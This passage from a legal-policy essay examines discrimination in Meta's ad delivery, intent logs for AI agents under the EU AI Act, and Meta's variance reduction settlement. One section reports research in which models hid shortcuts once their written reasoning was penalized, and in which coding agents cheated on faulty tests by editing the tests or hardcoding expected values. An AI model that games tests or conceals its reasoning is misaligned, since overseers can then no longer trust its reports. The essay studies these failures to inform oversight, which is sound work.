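|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Mechanic | 96% men | 24 times |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Nursery nurse | 95% women | 19 times |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Pilot | 75% men | 3 times |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | Psychologist | 77% women | 3.3 times |
| Six countries, 2022–2023 | Mechanic | 91% men | 10 times |
| Six countries, 2022–2023 | Preschool teacher | 79% women | 3.7 times |
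| French case | Pilot | 85% men | 5.7 times |
| French case | Childcare worker | 94% women | 16 times |

In response to the British results, Facebook said that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". This describes the system's aim but does not explain the figures.

Global Witness also tested targeting in 2021 by submitting job ads that deliberately excluded women or people over 55. Facebook approved them. It had asked the group to confirm that it complied with the company's policy against discrimination, but apparently did not check whether this was true. Global Witness withdrew the ads before anyone saw them.

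As experiments, the delivery tests are weaker than Imana and colleagues' audit of similar jobs, because mechanics and nursery nurses need different qualifications.

Under Article 19 of the directive, European claimants need only establish facts from which discrimination can reasonably be presumed, and the other side must then prove that there was none. Claimants may not have to explain what caused the disadvantage. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic minority civil servants failed a promotion test more often than their colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants did not have to explain why. Meta could therefore have to fill a gap in Global Witness's evidence that would trouble a statistician.

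### The Dutch and French findings

Global Witness, the Dutch group Bureau Clara Wichmann and the French group Fondation des Femmes filed four complaints against Meta in June 2023, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. The complaints went to the equality body and the data protection authority in both France and the Netherlands.

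The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled first, on February 18, 2025. Because Meta was not hiring anyone, the Institute had to establish that Dutch equality law covered it. The Institute held that offering job ads on Facebook is a service and that service providers must not discriminate in providing it, as the complainants' lawyers explain in Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*. An American plaintiff cannot make this argument under Title VII.

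The Institute then found that Global Witness's tests raised a presumption of indirect sex discrimination. The algorithm learns from what users click, so without monitoring it can reinforce stereotypes. Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm but, MediaLaws reports, did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotyping. The Institute concluded that Meta had failed to rebut the presumption. Global Witness had also measured differences by age, but the Institute found no age discrimination.

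The Institute held that Meta has a duty of care to investigate how far its algorithm stereotypes people and to take measures to neutralize the effect, and that Meta had not shown that it met this duty. Meta's intentions had no part in this reasoning. This duty is close to the reasonable care that Ayres and Balkin propose. The Institute had taken a similar approach in September 2023, when it told the dating app Breeze that it could, and must, adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination.

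*Recruiter of computer?*, a guide for employers by the Institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), applies the same principle to hiring. It warns that algorithms can discriminate by accident and that the employer is responsible when they do. The parcel company could therefore be responsible for discrimination by a screening tool it bought in good faith. It is less certain that the company would also be responsible for how Meta delivers its ad, because it controls so little of that process.

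The French equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached its decision on October 10, 2025. Its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) summarizes the decision without naming the platform. According to the report, men and women each lose the chance to apply for jobs held mostly by the other sex. Women may suffer a further loss if the jobs they don't see are better paid. Together with research on discrimination by algorithms, the test results were enough for a presumption of indirect discrimination. The summary covers the platform's effects on users but not its aims. The Défenseur gave the company three months to ensure that its job ads did not discriminate.

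The Dutch and French bodies both called the discrimination indirect, although some of the evidence could suggest it was direct. The Dutch guide defines direct discrimination as an algorithm selecting people by a protected trait itself, and Meta had acknowledged that gender could be one of its algorithm's inputs. The French body even wrote, as translated in HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, that the system treats users differently "because of their gender". One likely reason for the label is that the Dutch complainants had asked only about indirect discrimination. They also had evidence of the system's results but not of how much weight it gave to sex.

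Meta argued throughout the Dutch case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it, Anadolu Ajansı reports. It also cited its targeting restrictions in a statement quoted by MediaLaws, saying, "We do not allow advertisers to target these ads based on gender." Those restrictions do not address the complaint, which was about how Meta delivered ads to a broad audience. Meta also rejected the French decision, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

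Neither finding is legally binding. The Dutch Institute issues opinions, which courts take into account, and it can ask a court to declare a practice unlawful or prohibit it. If the company ignores a recommendation from the Défenseur, the Défenseur can order it to act within a set period and, if it still does nothing, publish a special report that names it. The Défenseur can also submit its analysis to a court when someone sues, which it did in 120 cases in 2025.

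The three months expired in January 2026. The Défenseur's annual report, published that April, describes the case only up to the recommendation. In the interview that Anadolu Ajansı published on October 16, 2026, Bannor called the Dutch ruling a precedent, the first time an equality body had confirmed that a large technology company owed such a duty of care. She mentioned no later court case and no change to Meta's algorithm. So far, the findings have established how two public bodies read the law, but there is little sign that they have changed which ads women see in either country.

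### What an effects standard leaves unsolved

Someone who never saw a job ad has no rejection to complain about, unlike a woman who applied and was turned down. In a French survey that the Défenseur cites, only 4% of people who reported discrimination while looking for work had contacted a lawyer, an association or the Défenseur, or had taken legal action. One victim in five had not realized that what happened was discrimination. The survey leaves out people who still don't know they missed an ad, so it probably understates the problem for ads.

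Organizations can sometimes bring a discrimination case when no victim has come forward. In *Feryn* (2008), the director of a Belgian company that installed garage doors said publicly that he would not hire immigrants because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court of Justice held that this was direct discrimination even though no rejected applicant had come forward, and that national law may let an equality body bring such a case. With an optimizer there is no public statement like the director's to rely on, so somebody has to think of testing it and pay for the test ads.

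The legal test is whether a practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, and the result depends on whom the court compares. Women made up 15% of the audience for the French pilot ad. If half of the eligible users were women, they were badly underrepresented. But if only qualified pilots could use the ad and 6% of them were women, then women were overrepresented, at two and a half times their share of the people who could apply. The broader comparison would suit a training post for beginners, and the narrower one would suit a job for experienced captains.

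European law has no general equivalent of the American 80% guideline, so even when the baseline is agreed, it is unclear how large a gap must be to require a justification. An audience for a childcare job that is 94% women is an easier case than the parcel company's audience, which was 66% men. A court would have to decide whether the smaller gap was large enough.

The complainants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, called Meta's algorithm a "black box" in *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*. The Court of Justice considered an opaque pay system in *Danfoss* (1989). Women at a Danish manufacturer earned 6.85% less than men on average, but could not tell how the company had calculated each person's pay. The Court held that when a pay system is wholly opaque and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the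 system does not discriminate. A similar rule would help people who can measure an ad's audience but cannot inspect the ad auction.

The Court was less generous to individuals in *Meister* (2012). A German company had twice rejected Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, without an interview. She wanted to know whether it had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court held that EU equality law gave her no right to that information, although refusing to provide any could count against the company. A woman who asked Meta why she never saw the warehouse ad would have even less information than Meister, who knew which job she had missed.

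Public bodies can learn more about a system than outside testers can, because they can demand information. The Défenseur investigated a French platform that pays people for small online tasks, and brought in researchers to analyze its algorithms. They found an opaque rating system that could make workers lose points and therefore income. The Défenseur concluded that the system risked indirect discrimination against people in a precarious economic position. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the evidence the Défenseur describes came from ads bought by campaigners and from published research. Such tests can show that an audience was skewed, but not which change to the system would correct it.

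## What a log of declared intent records and what it misses

When campaigners complained that Meta's system skewed job ads in the Netherlands, the company pointed to its rule that advertisers may not target such ads by gender. Operators often answer complaints about outcomes with evidence of what they meant to do. Platforms, lawmakers and engineers have begun to collect that evidence systematically in intent logs, which contain the declared intent of an operator or an AI agent, often beside the action that followed and in a form that makes tampering detectable.

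Such a log is an attractive safeguard against discrimination because it is cheap, needs no data on anyone's sex or race, and addresses why someone acted, the question that decided *Feeney*. Whether it could help the women who missed the warehouse ad depends on what it contains.

### What advertisers and AI providers declare

The label that Meta requires on job ads is a simple declaration. Platforms may also ask advertisers to certify that they follow the rules against discrimination. Global Witness gave Facebook this certification in 2021 for test ads that excluded women or older people, and the ads' settings showed that it was false.

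A certification still has some value, because an advertiser that has signed one can't easily claim it didn't know the rule. But the parcel company could sign honestly, since it excluded nobody. Neither the label nor the certification covers ad delivery, which Meta controls.

The EU's AI Act requires more of providers, the companies that build AI systems. Many of their duties depend on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use the provider has in mind, as stated in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. *"Intended Purpose" vs. "Effect" Under the EU AI Act*, a newsletter article from AI Law Decoded, points out that risk classification, documentation and testing all follow from that stated purpose. Providers therefore help define their own obligations.

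The Act's list of high-risk uses, in a copy published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, includes systems intended "to place targeted job advertisements". The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyzes people's browsing and characteristics to place job ads on social media, and Faegre Drinker interprets the Commission's draft guidelines the same way in *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI Implications for the Workplace*. Meta could answer that its delivery system is meant for ads in general, and that answer has some force because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own statements.

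Under Article 12, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) shows that this duty is not yet in effect, because lawmakers postponed it from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, which include recruitment. For AI in regulated products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally exempts systems already on the market by then, unless their design later changes significantly. Meta revises its models often, so the duty would probably apply to Meta eventually, but the company could dispute whether any given revision was significant.

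The Article requires a system to log events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. It lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The Article has no such list for job ads. Since the risks include those to fundamental rights, a lawyer could argue that the sex of an ad's audience is a relevant event, but a provider that logged only errors and model updates could reply that the text doesn't explicitly require it to record this.

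### How an AI agent's intent log works

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task by using other software. The parcel company could ask one to write and place its job ad. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that people should be able to trace each consequential action to a human, confirm that it stayed within what that person delegated, and contest it afterward. Ordinary access records show that an agent had permission to act, but not why it acted.

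*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes recording the reason as well. It is an Internet-Draft, a single-author working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft is not itself a standard, and it expires on December 10, 2026.

In this design, the agent must declare four main things before each action:

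- **Its goal**, in up to 500 characters.
- **Its reasoning basis**, which is a category (such as following a rule, following an instruction or drawing an inference) and an explanation of up to 1,000 characters.
- **Its confidence** that the action is appropriate, from 0 to 1.
- **Whether a person should decide first.** If the agent answers that human judgment is required, the action waits.

The declaration then goes through these steps:

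1. The agent sends its declaration together with its request to act. A program called the enforcement component sits between the agent and the systems it acts on, and rejects any request without a declaration.
2. The enforcement component signs the declaration and writes it to the log before deciding whether to allow the action.
3. It checks the request against the operator's rules, which can refer to the declaration. One of Sato's examples allows a payment only if the agent declares that it is following an instruction. Another lets the agent close a booking only if it declares a confidence of at least 0.8.
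4. It either lets the action run or refuses it, and records the result. An agent that meets a refusal also gets a list of actions it may take instead.
5. After the action, it compares the name of the action the agent requested with the name of the action that ran. If they differ by even one character, the agent must stop until a person has reviewed the case.

The order of these steps is the design's main strength. An employer facing a lawsuit can come up with a respectable reason for its decision long after making it. A declaration signed before the action prevents this, as long as the enforcement component is secure.

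Sato argues that the declarations would satisfy Article 12, but the Article concerns events and doesn't mention goals or reasons. An operator could log every reason its agent gave and still omit the events that reveal a risk.

### A log in which every entry is true

Suppose the parcel company's hiring manager tells an agent to advertise the warehouse job to everyone nearby who could do it, and the agent places the ad on Meta's platforms. The table shows the resulting record, including Meta's label and a certification.

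| Entry | Content | Why it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Employment ad | The ad is for a job |
| Certification | The company follows the policy against discrimination | The company excluded nobody |
| Goal | "Reach as many suitable adults nearby as possible" | The manager asked for this, and the agent had no other aim |
| Reasoning basis | Instruction from the hiring manager | The manager gave the instruction |
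| Confidence | 0.9 | This was the agent's estimate, and it had no reason to make a lower one |
| Human judgment needed | None | The manager had already approved the task |
| Action requested | Place ad | The agent requested this |
| Action executed | Place ad: all adults within 15 miles, link clicks as the goal, $10 a day | Meta received these settings |
| Result | Permitted | The company's rules allow job ads that are open to everyone |
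| Match check | Matched | The agent requested "place ad", and "place ad" ran |

Suppose delivery then works as in the earlier truck video example, where 500 men and 500 women could see the ad and the budget covered 500 impressions. The ad reaches 400 men and 100 women, so its audience is 80% male.

An auditor who checked the entries one by one would find none that was false or misleading. The log omits the audience because neither Meta's label nor Sato's format has a required field for it.

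The meaning of "suitable" also changes along the way. The manager means people who can lift boxes and get to the warehouse. Meta's menu has no such goal, so the agent selects the closest option, link clicks, and Meta's model then targets people likely to click. Sato's format requires the agent to record the manager's version but makes the settings an optional part of the entry for the executed action. A log could therefore follow the format exactly and omit the selection of clicks, which influenced the audience more than anything else the agent did.

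A company that offered this log as evidence of fair advertising would be relying on four premises:

- Nobody has altered the record or left anything out.
- The agent acted on the aim it declared.
- The action matched the declaration.
- The effects followed from the aim.

In the warehouse example, the log fails only on the last of these. In practice, each of the others can fail too.

### Is the record intact and complete?

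Cryptography can largely solve the problem of alteration. A signature shows who wrote an entry. A hash chain gives each entry a short code computed from the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If an outside party holds a copy of a recent code, the operator can't rebuild the whole chain without being detected.

These methods protect existing entries, but they can't reveal an entry that nobody wrote. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain over those logs detected none of them, while a log kept outside that software detected all 28.

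Zhao also proves why this happens, using a firm whose policy requires a person's permission for certain emails. In one possible history, the agent sends two such emails, both with permission. In another, it also sends a third without permission and leaves it out of the log. The log is identical in both histories, and every signature verifies, so a rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict for both. A finding of compliance would be wrong about the second history and a finding of violation would be wrong about the first, so the only sound verdict is that the log can't settle the question.

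A mail server that the agent does not control would record the third email and so distinguish the two histories. Zhao therefore requires anyone making a claim about an agent to name the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes each record, and the rule for deciding. One clear violation can disprove a claim that every action complied, but supporting that claim takes records that would have captured any violation.

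Sato's design partly meets this requirement. In its two stricter versions, the enforcement component runs separately from the agent and holds the signing key. In the simplest version, the component can be a library inside the agent's software, and Sato accepts that this version needs outside corroboration.

Sato also allows simple agents to submit a reduced declaration without a goal, a reason or a confidence level. The enforcement component then records the reason as unspecified and the confidence as 0.5. A reader who missed the note about the reduced format could mistake that number for the agent's own estimate.

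### Did the agent act on the aim it declared?

Sato describes the log as "Declaration, Not Proof" and warns that a compromised or hostile agent may misstate its reasoning. An agent can also do this without hostile purpose. A language model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by producing plausible text, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the decision.

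Researchers can test whether a detail affects a decision by changing only that detail. Suppose a model recommends interviews for 60 of 100 résumés when they carry women's names, and for 50 of the same résumés when they carry men's names. The name changed the decision for at least ten résumés. The written reasons may still mention only experience, and describe it accurately, while omitting the effect of the name.

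Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran tests of this kind in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. When they added realistic details to the task, such as a company's name, a description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by race and sex by up to 12%. Earlier studies had suggested that simply instructing a model not to discriminate could remove such differences. All the models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Models could also infer an applicant's background from clues such as their college. The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning.

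Karvonen and Marks then found and neutralized the patterns of activity inside the models that corresponded to race and sex. The differences usually fell below 1% and never exceeded 2.5%. This is strong evidence that the models' internal representations of race and sex had been affecting their decisions, even though the models had given other written reasons, which an intent log would have stored.

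More recently, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search with software that proposes factors that might influence a model and varies them in applications for jobs, loans and university places. The software flags any factor that changes the decisions without appearing in the model's stated reasons. It flagged race and sex, which earlier researchers had identified, and factors nobody had specified in advance, such as fluency in Spanish.

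Using stated reasons for enforcement can make them less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed 61% fewer shortcuts, but this did not mean it took fewer, because the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had already seen a similar effect in a deliberate experiment. When they penalized a model for reasoning openly about cheating on programming tasks, it kept cheating but concealed its intent (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, 2025).

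Intent logs could create the same pressure. If a rule allowed an action only when the agent declared a confidence of at least 0.8, an agent trained to finish its tasks would learn to declare at least 0.8. If a company blocked every action whose stated reason mentioned sex, it would probably see fewer such reasons, but it couldn't conclude that sex had less influence on the agent's actions. A log is more informative when the agent gains nothing by wording its reasons carefully.

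A person could write the declaration instead. Haryanto, in *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, proposes that an accountable human or institution write a mandate for each aim, with limits, an expiry date and the name of someone who decides doubtful cases. The agent can't create or change these mandates. It proposes actions, and a separate program checks each one against the mandate.

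This makes it much clearer what the company asked for, but the agent still has to interpret a word like "suitable". Haryanto's design includes a second language model to catch actions that follow the wording of a mandate but violate its purpose. That model could have the same blind spots as the first. Haryanto presents the design as a concept for others to build and test.

### Did the action match the declaration?

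Sato's match check compares only the names of actions. If the warehouse agent had requested "place ad" and then placed an ad that excluded women, the check would still have found a match. Someone could discover the exclusion from the ad's settings if the log included them, or the company could write a rule against such exclusions. Zhao finds a similar gap in another draft standard for AI agents. Its minimum audit fields include the requested action but not details such as an email's recipient.

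The check is useful for detecting security problems. According to Sato, a mismatch could mean a software error, an agent that someone took over after it made its declaration, or an action that changed between declaration and execution. An honest agent with a biased tool has none of these problems.

*EPISTEME* (Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues, 2026) tests a more ambitious design for coding agents, which write and edit software. The design compares an agent's declarations with measured effects. Before running a command, the agent must give a reason and choose one of seven types of intent, such as collecting information, testing a hypothesis or making a lasting change. EPISTEME then compares the files before and after the command. If the agent declares that it is only collecting information but a file changes, EPISTEME records a contradiction.

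The researchers tried this on 206 programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so an agent could complete them only by cheating. An honest agent would report the faulty test, but a dishonest one could edit it or write code that produced the wrong answer it expected. Two people read the stated reasons and judged whether those reasons disclosed the cheating.

| | Qwen3-235B | Mistral Large 3 | Total |
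|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs | 197 | 203 | 400 |
| Runs with cheating | 18 | 31 | 49 |
| Agent's own reasons disclosed it | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Effects contradicted the declared type | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neither exposed it | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The log exposed 44 of the 49 cheating runs (90%), and in all 44 the agent had disclosed the cheating in its own words. One agent wrote that it would use "a hardcoded lookup table of expected values to pass the unit tests". The comparison with effects caught only three runs, and the agents had admitted the cheating in those too.

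The comparison caught none of the 33 runs in which an agent wrote code to fit the faulty test, partly because agents made those changes with editing tools, and EPISTEME itself assigns the type for those tools. Asking the agent to choose a type would probably not have helped much, because an agent that writes a false answer into a program and declares "a lasting change" has described its action correctly, as the warehouse agent did when it declared "place ad".

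The five hidden cases show how true statements can conceal an act. In one, the agent changed a test and gave as its reason, "The test expecting 0 is incorrect." The test was incorrect, but the stated reason left out the agent's edit.

The 90% figure is good evidence that asking agents for their reasons can be useful. But it comes from only two models, in a setting where EPISTEME did not act on its findings, so an agent lost nothing by confessing. The results from Google and OpenAI suggest that the rate could fall if developers trained agents against such confessions. The agents also confessed to something they knew they were doing, and an agent that has never seen its ad's audience can't disclose that the audience is skewed.

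### Did the effects follow from the aim?

EPISTEME can measure effects because its agents work in a closed environment. They have no internet access, and every lasting change is made to files that the software can inspect. But an ad takes effect on Meta's servers and other people's screens, so the last event the agent can observe is Meta accepting the order.

Zhao's argument about two histories also applies here. Suppose that in one history the warehouse ad reaches 250 men and 250 women, and in the other it reaches 400 men and 100 women. The manager gives the same instruction in both, and the agent places the same order. The log entries are identical, so nobody can tell from them which audience saw the ad. Better signatures, a more honest agent or a longer explanation wouldn't change this.

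A claim such as "our job ads reach men and women alike" is also too vague to check by Zhao's standard. The company could instead claim that, according to Meta's figures, women's share of the audience for each job ad in March was within five percentage points of their share of the people eligible to see it. In the warehouse example, women made up 50% of the eligible people and 20% of the audience, so Meta's figures would disprove the claim, but someone with only the agent's log could not check it.

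Haryanto's mandates could include a limit of this kind. In one example, an agent may recommend spending only if the company has at least six months of cash left. The parcel company could tell its agent to pause an ad and alert the hiring manager whenever women's share of the audience fell below 40%. The agent would need regular figures from Meta to apply the limit. The measurement would then provide the safeguard, and the declared aim would only help explain why someone had set the limit.

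### What an intent log can establish

A log is most useful against deliberate exclusion. If Global Witness's 2021 ads had been real, a record of their settings alongside the signed certification would have been strong evidence of intentional discrimination. An employer might avoid writing down an unlawful aim, but it can't use targeting to exclude women without choosing a setting that does so, so the settings in a log are usually better evidence than the explanations.

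Logs can also show when an operator learned of a problem. Suppose the parcel company's agent copies Meta's audience figures into the log each Friday, and the manager opens the entry for March 6, which shows an 80% male audience. Until then, the manager was at worst negligent. If the manager renews the same ad every week until June, the log shows that the manager knew about the pattern and kept running the ad. That would still not prove a discriminatory purpose under *Feeney*, but it would matter under any standard of reasonable care.

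This may give a company that fears lawsuits an incentive not to record the figures. Courts are willing to treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which reduces the incentive somewhat, and a rule requiring companies to record the figures would remove it.

Logs help assign responsibility. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the parties disagree about whether Workday's AI features scored most of the people who joined the age claim. A complete event log could settle that, and could also show whether an employer, an agent or a software supplier chose a particular setting.

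In Zhao's worked example, an agent logs that a user confirmed an email in its chat window, but the separate server that issues permissions has no record of a confirmation. The log shows only that the chat window registered a confirmation under the user's account, not that the user had authority to approve the email or understood what it contained.

Even a perfect chain of approvals would not include the ad auction. Surapani and colleagues trace authority from a person, through the organization and its agents, to the external software that carries out the request. For the parcel company, that software is Meta's ad system, which then makes thousands of choices about who sees the ad. The manager delegated placing the ad, but had no authority over those choices and so could not delegate them.

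### Where the AI Act looks at effects

The AI Act relies on declared purposes only in part. Its ban on manipulation, in effect since February 2025, covers systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect of" materially distorting people's behavior. Under the Act's explanatory text, quoted in AI Law Decoded, the ban can apply even if the company intended no harm. A provider accused of manipulation therefore can't defend itself with a log of harmless declared purposes.

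The ban would not cover the warehouse ad. It applies only when a manipulative technique distorts a person's decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A woman who never sees the ad has missed an opportunity, but nobody has manipulated her into a decision. The ban's wording is still relevant because it contrasts with Article 12, which requires logging "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system".

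The 2026 amendments set different tests for sellers and users of AI systems that create intimate images of people without their consent. A company may not sell such a system if its purpose is to make these images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban covers users only if their purpose is to make such images. A similar rule for job ads would fit what Meta and the parcel company can each see and control. Meta would be responsible for foreseeable skew that it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent, and the parcel company only for skew it wanted.

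AI Law Decoded lists other duties that depend on effects. From December 2027, organizations that use high-risk systems must monitor how those systems operate, and the serious incidents that must be reported include violations of fundamental rights. The article complains that many companies know how to document a purpose, but almost none can show what their systems do to people.

### The fields that would reveal skew

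An ad log would need four further fields to show the skew in the warehouse example.

| Field | Entry in the warehouse example | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Link clicks, as a substitute for suitable applicants | The company's agent for the selection, Meta for how its system applies it |
| Eligible audience | 500 men and 500 women | Meta |
| Actual audience | 400 men and 100 women | Meta |
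| Alternatives tried | None | The company's agent for its own settings, Meta for changes to delivery |

Comparing the two audience fields shows a skew of 30 percentage points and that an eligible woman was a quarter as likely as an eligible man to see the ad. Either field alone would be ambiguous, since an audience that is 80% male is unremarkable if 80% of the eligible people are men.

The objective indicates where to look for a cause. It should be recorded as the setting the agent selected, in the platform's own terms, not as a description such as "reach suitable adults". The alternatives matter because a case in the United States or Europe can depend on whether a less harmful practice would have met the same need. An entry might show that the agent ran the same ad for two days with reach as the goal, and give the audience and number of applications for each version. An entry of "none"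 is also useful, especially if it appears beside the same skewed figures for three months.

Even with all four fields, the log would not show whether the truck videos were a proxy for sex. Finding that out takes the kind of analysis described earlier, but someone reading the log would have reason to do it.

Meta would have to supply most of this information. Its figures are an independent record of the kind Zhao requires when the parcel company makes a claim about its own agent, but outside audits would still be needed to check them when the claim is about Meta's delivery system. European equality bodies may find this easier in future because the 2026 amendments give them access, through the authorities that enforce the Act, to documentation that companies keep under it. But they can obtain only what a company has recorded, and Article 12 doesn't list any of these four fields for job ads.

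Recording race would be harder than recording sex, because European data protection law gives data on ethnic origin special protection. The amendments let providers of high-risk systems use such data when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. Organizations that use these systems are allowed to do something similar but are not required to look for bias. A log could store totals for each group, which would preserve evidence of skew without keeping a record of anyone's ethnicity.

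The evidence also has to last long enough for someone to use it. According to AI Law Decoded, organizations that use high-risk systems must keep their logs for at least six months. Global Witness filed its Dutch complaint in June 2023 and got a ruling in February 2025, so a log kept for the minimum period could have been deleted more than a year before the ruling.

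## Correcting outcomes instead of checking intent: Meta's variance reduction system

In January 2023, under a settlement with the Justice Department, Meta began recording two of the four missing fields, the eligible audience and the actual audience, for housing ads in the United States. The settlement also required Meta to change ad delivery to bring the two audiences closer together. Nobody had to establish what Meta or any advertiser had intended.

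### The case and the settlement

HUD opened the case with a complaint in August 2018, and on March 28, 2019 it charged Facebook with violating the Fair Housing Act through both its targeting options and its ad delivery. Facebook chose to have a federal court decide the charge. The Justice Department then had 30 days to sue, but it and Facebook agreed to extend the deadline while they negotiated. The Justice Department filed its complaint on June 21, 2022, together with the *Settlement Agreement* (2022).

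According to the Justice Department's summary, the complaint alleged that Meta fed information related to users' sex and race into the algorithms that predict which ads are most relevant to each user, and that, as a result, the people who saw a housing ad differed by sex and race from the people the advertiser had targeted. This is a stronger claim than that an optimizer without such information found proxies for sex and race. Meta denied any wrongdoing. It settled before the court heard evidence, so no judge decided whether skewed delivery breaks the law or whether a violation would require intent.

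Meta agreed to keep its limits on targeting, withdraw Special Ad Audiences for housing ads, keep housing ads in a library that anyone can search, and teach fair housing law to the staff who build its ad ranking. It also paid $115,054, which the Justice Department describes as the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time.

Another term kept a safeguard based on declared intent. Since October 2018, Meta had required housing advertisers to certify that they obeyed anti-discrimination laws. This requirement was already in place when HUD brought its charge, but it had no bearing on the part of the charge about ad delivery. To address that part, Meta agreed to build the variance reduction system.

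The agreement was set to lapse at the end of 2022 unless the two sides agreed on targets for the system. They did so in January 2023, after a short extension, and court oversight then ran until June 27, 2026. In return, the government gave up its existing claims and promised not to bring a new fair housing suit over the same allegations during that time.

### How the system works

The system compares two shares for each group. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and saw any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw.

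**eligible ratio = all ads shown to eligible people in the group ÷ all ads shown to eligible people**

**delivery ratio = this ad's impressions among the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions**

**variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

The settlement uses "variance" to mean a kind of skew, not the usual statistical measure. Imana and colleagues give an example in which men and women each account for 0.5 of the eligible impressions, but men receive 0.4 of the ad's impressions and women receive 0.6. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so the platform would have to move 10% of the ad's impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. The formula halves the sum because each moved impression reduces both the men's gap and the women's gap.

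The calculation for race works the same way, with four groups: Black, Hispanic, white and other. Suppose their shares of the eligible audience are 15%, 20%, 55% and 10%, and their shares of the ad's impressions are 25%, 15%, 50% and 10%. The differences add up to 20 points, and the variance is half of that, again 10%.

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles. It estimates race from surname and ZIP code, and counts someone as a member of a racial group if the estimated probability exceeds 50%. It uses these estimates only in totals, and adds random noise so that nobody can infer one person's estimated race.

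Once an ad starts running, the correction goes through a repeating cycle:

1. After a set number of impressions, the system counts them by group, adds noise and calculates the variance.
2. When the ad could next be shown to someone, a model receives the latest variance and an embedding that summarizes that person. It does not receive the person's sex or race.
3. The model predicts whether a higher or lower bid for this person would reduce the variance.
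4. The system multiplies the bid accordingly, and the auction goes ahead as usual.

In the earlier auction example, the parcel company's bid of $1.50 a click was too low to win Maria's slot. A multiplier of 1.28 would raise the bid to $1.92, just enough for her to see the ad. The system could also reduce the variance by multiplying the bid for Daniel by less than 0.77, so that he wouldn't see the ad either, but then Maria still wouldn't learn about the job. Advertisers don't learn which multipliers Meta used or what they cost.

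### The targets and the outside check

The settlement sets targets for coverage, the percentage of housing ads whose variance is at or below a threshold, rather than requiring every ad to match its eligible audience. A letter to the court (Justice Department, 2023) sets these targets in three stages. By April 2023, 82.6% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a variance by sex of 10% or less, and this target rose to 91.7% by December. The target for estimated race rose from 72.2% to 81.0% over the same period. Targets were slightly lower for the wider set of ads with at least 300 impressions.

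An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, checked the results every four months. Its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), published that June, covers January to April 2024, and its October report of the same title covers May to August.

| Ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.5% | 95.1% |
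| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 87.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.9% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 64.3% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, though in early 2024 its margin on the target for a variance by race of 10% or less was under two percentage points. Guidehouse recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied for each ad and got exactly the same results. Guidehouse had no records of individual users, so it tested whether Meta's method worked on invented users and ads.

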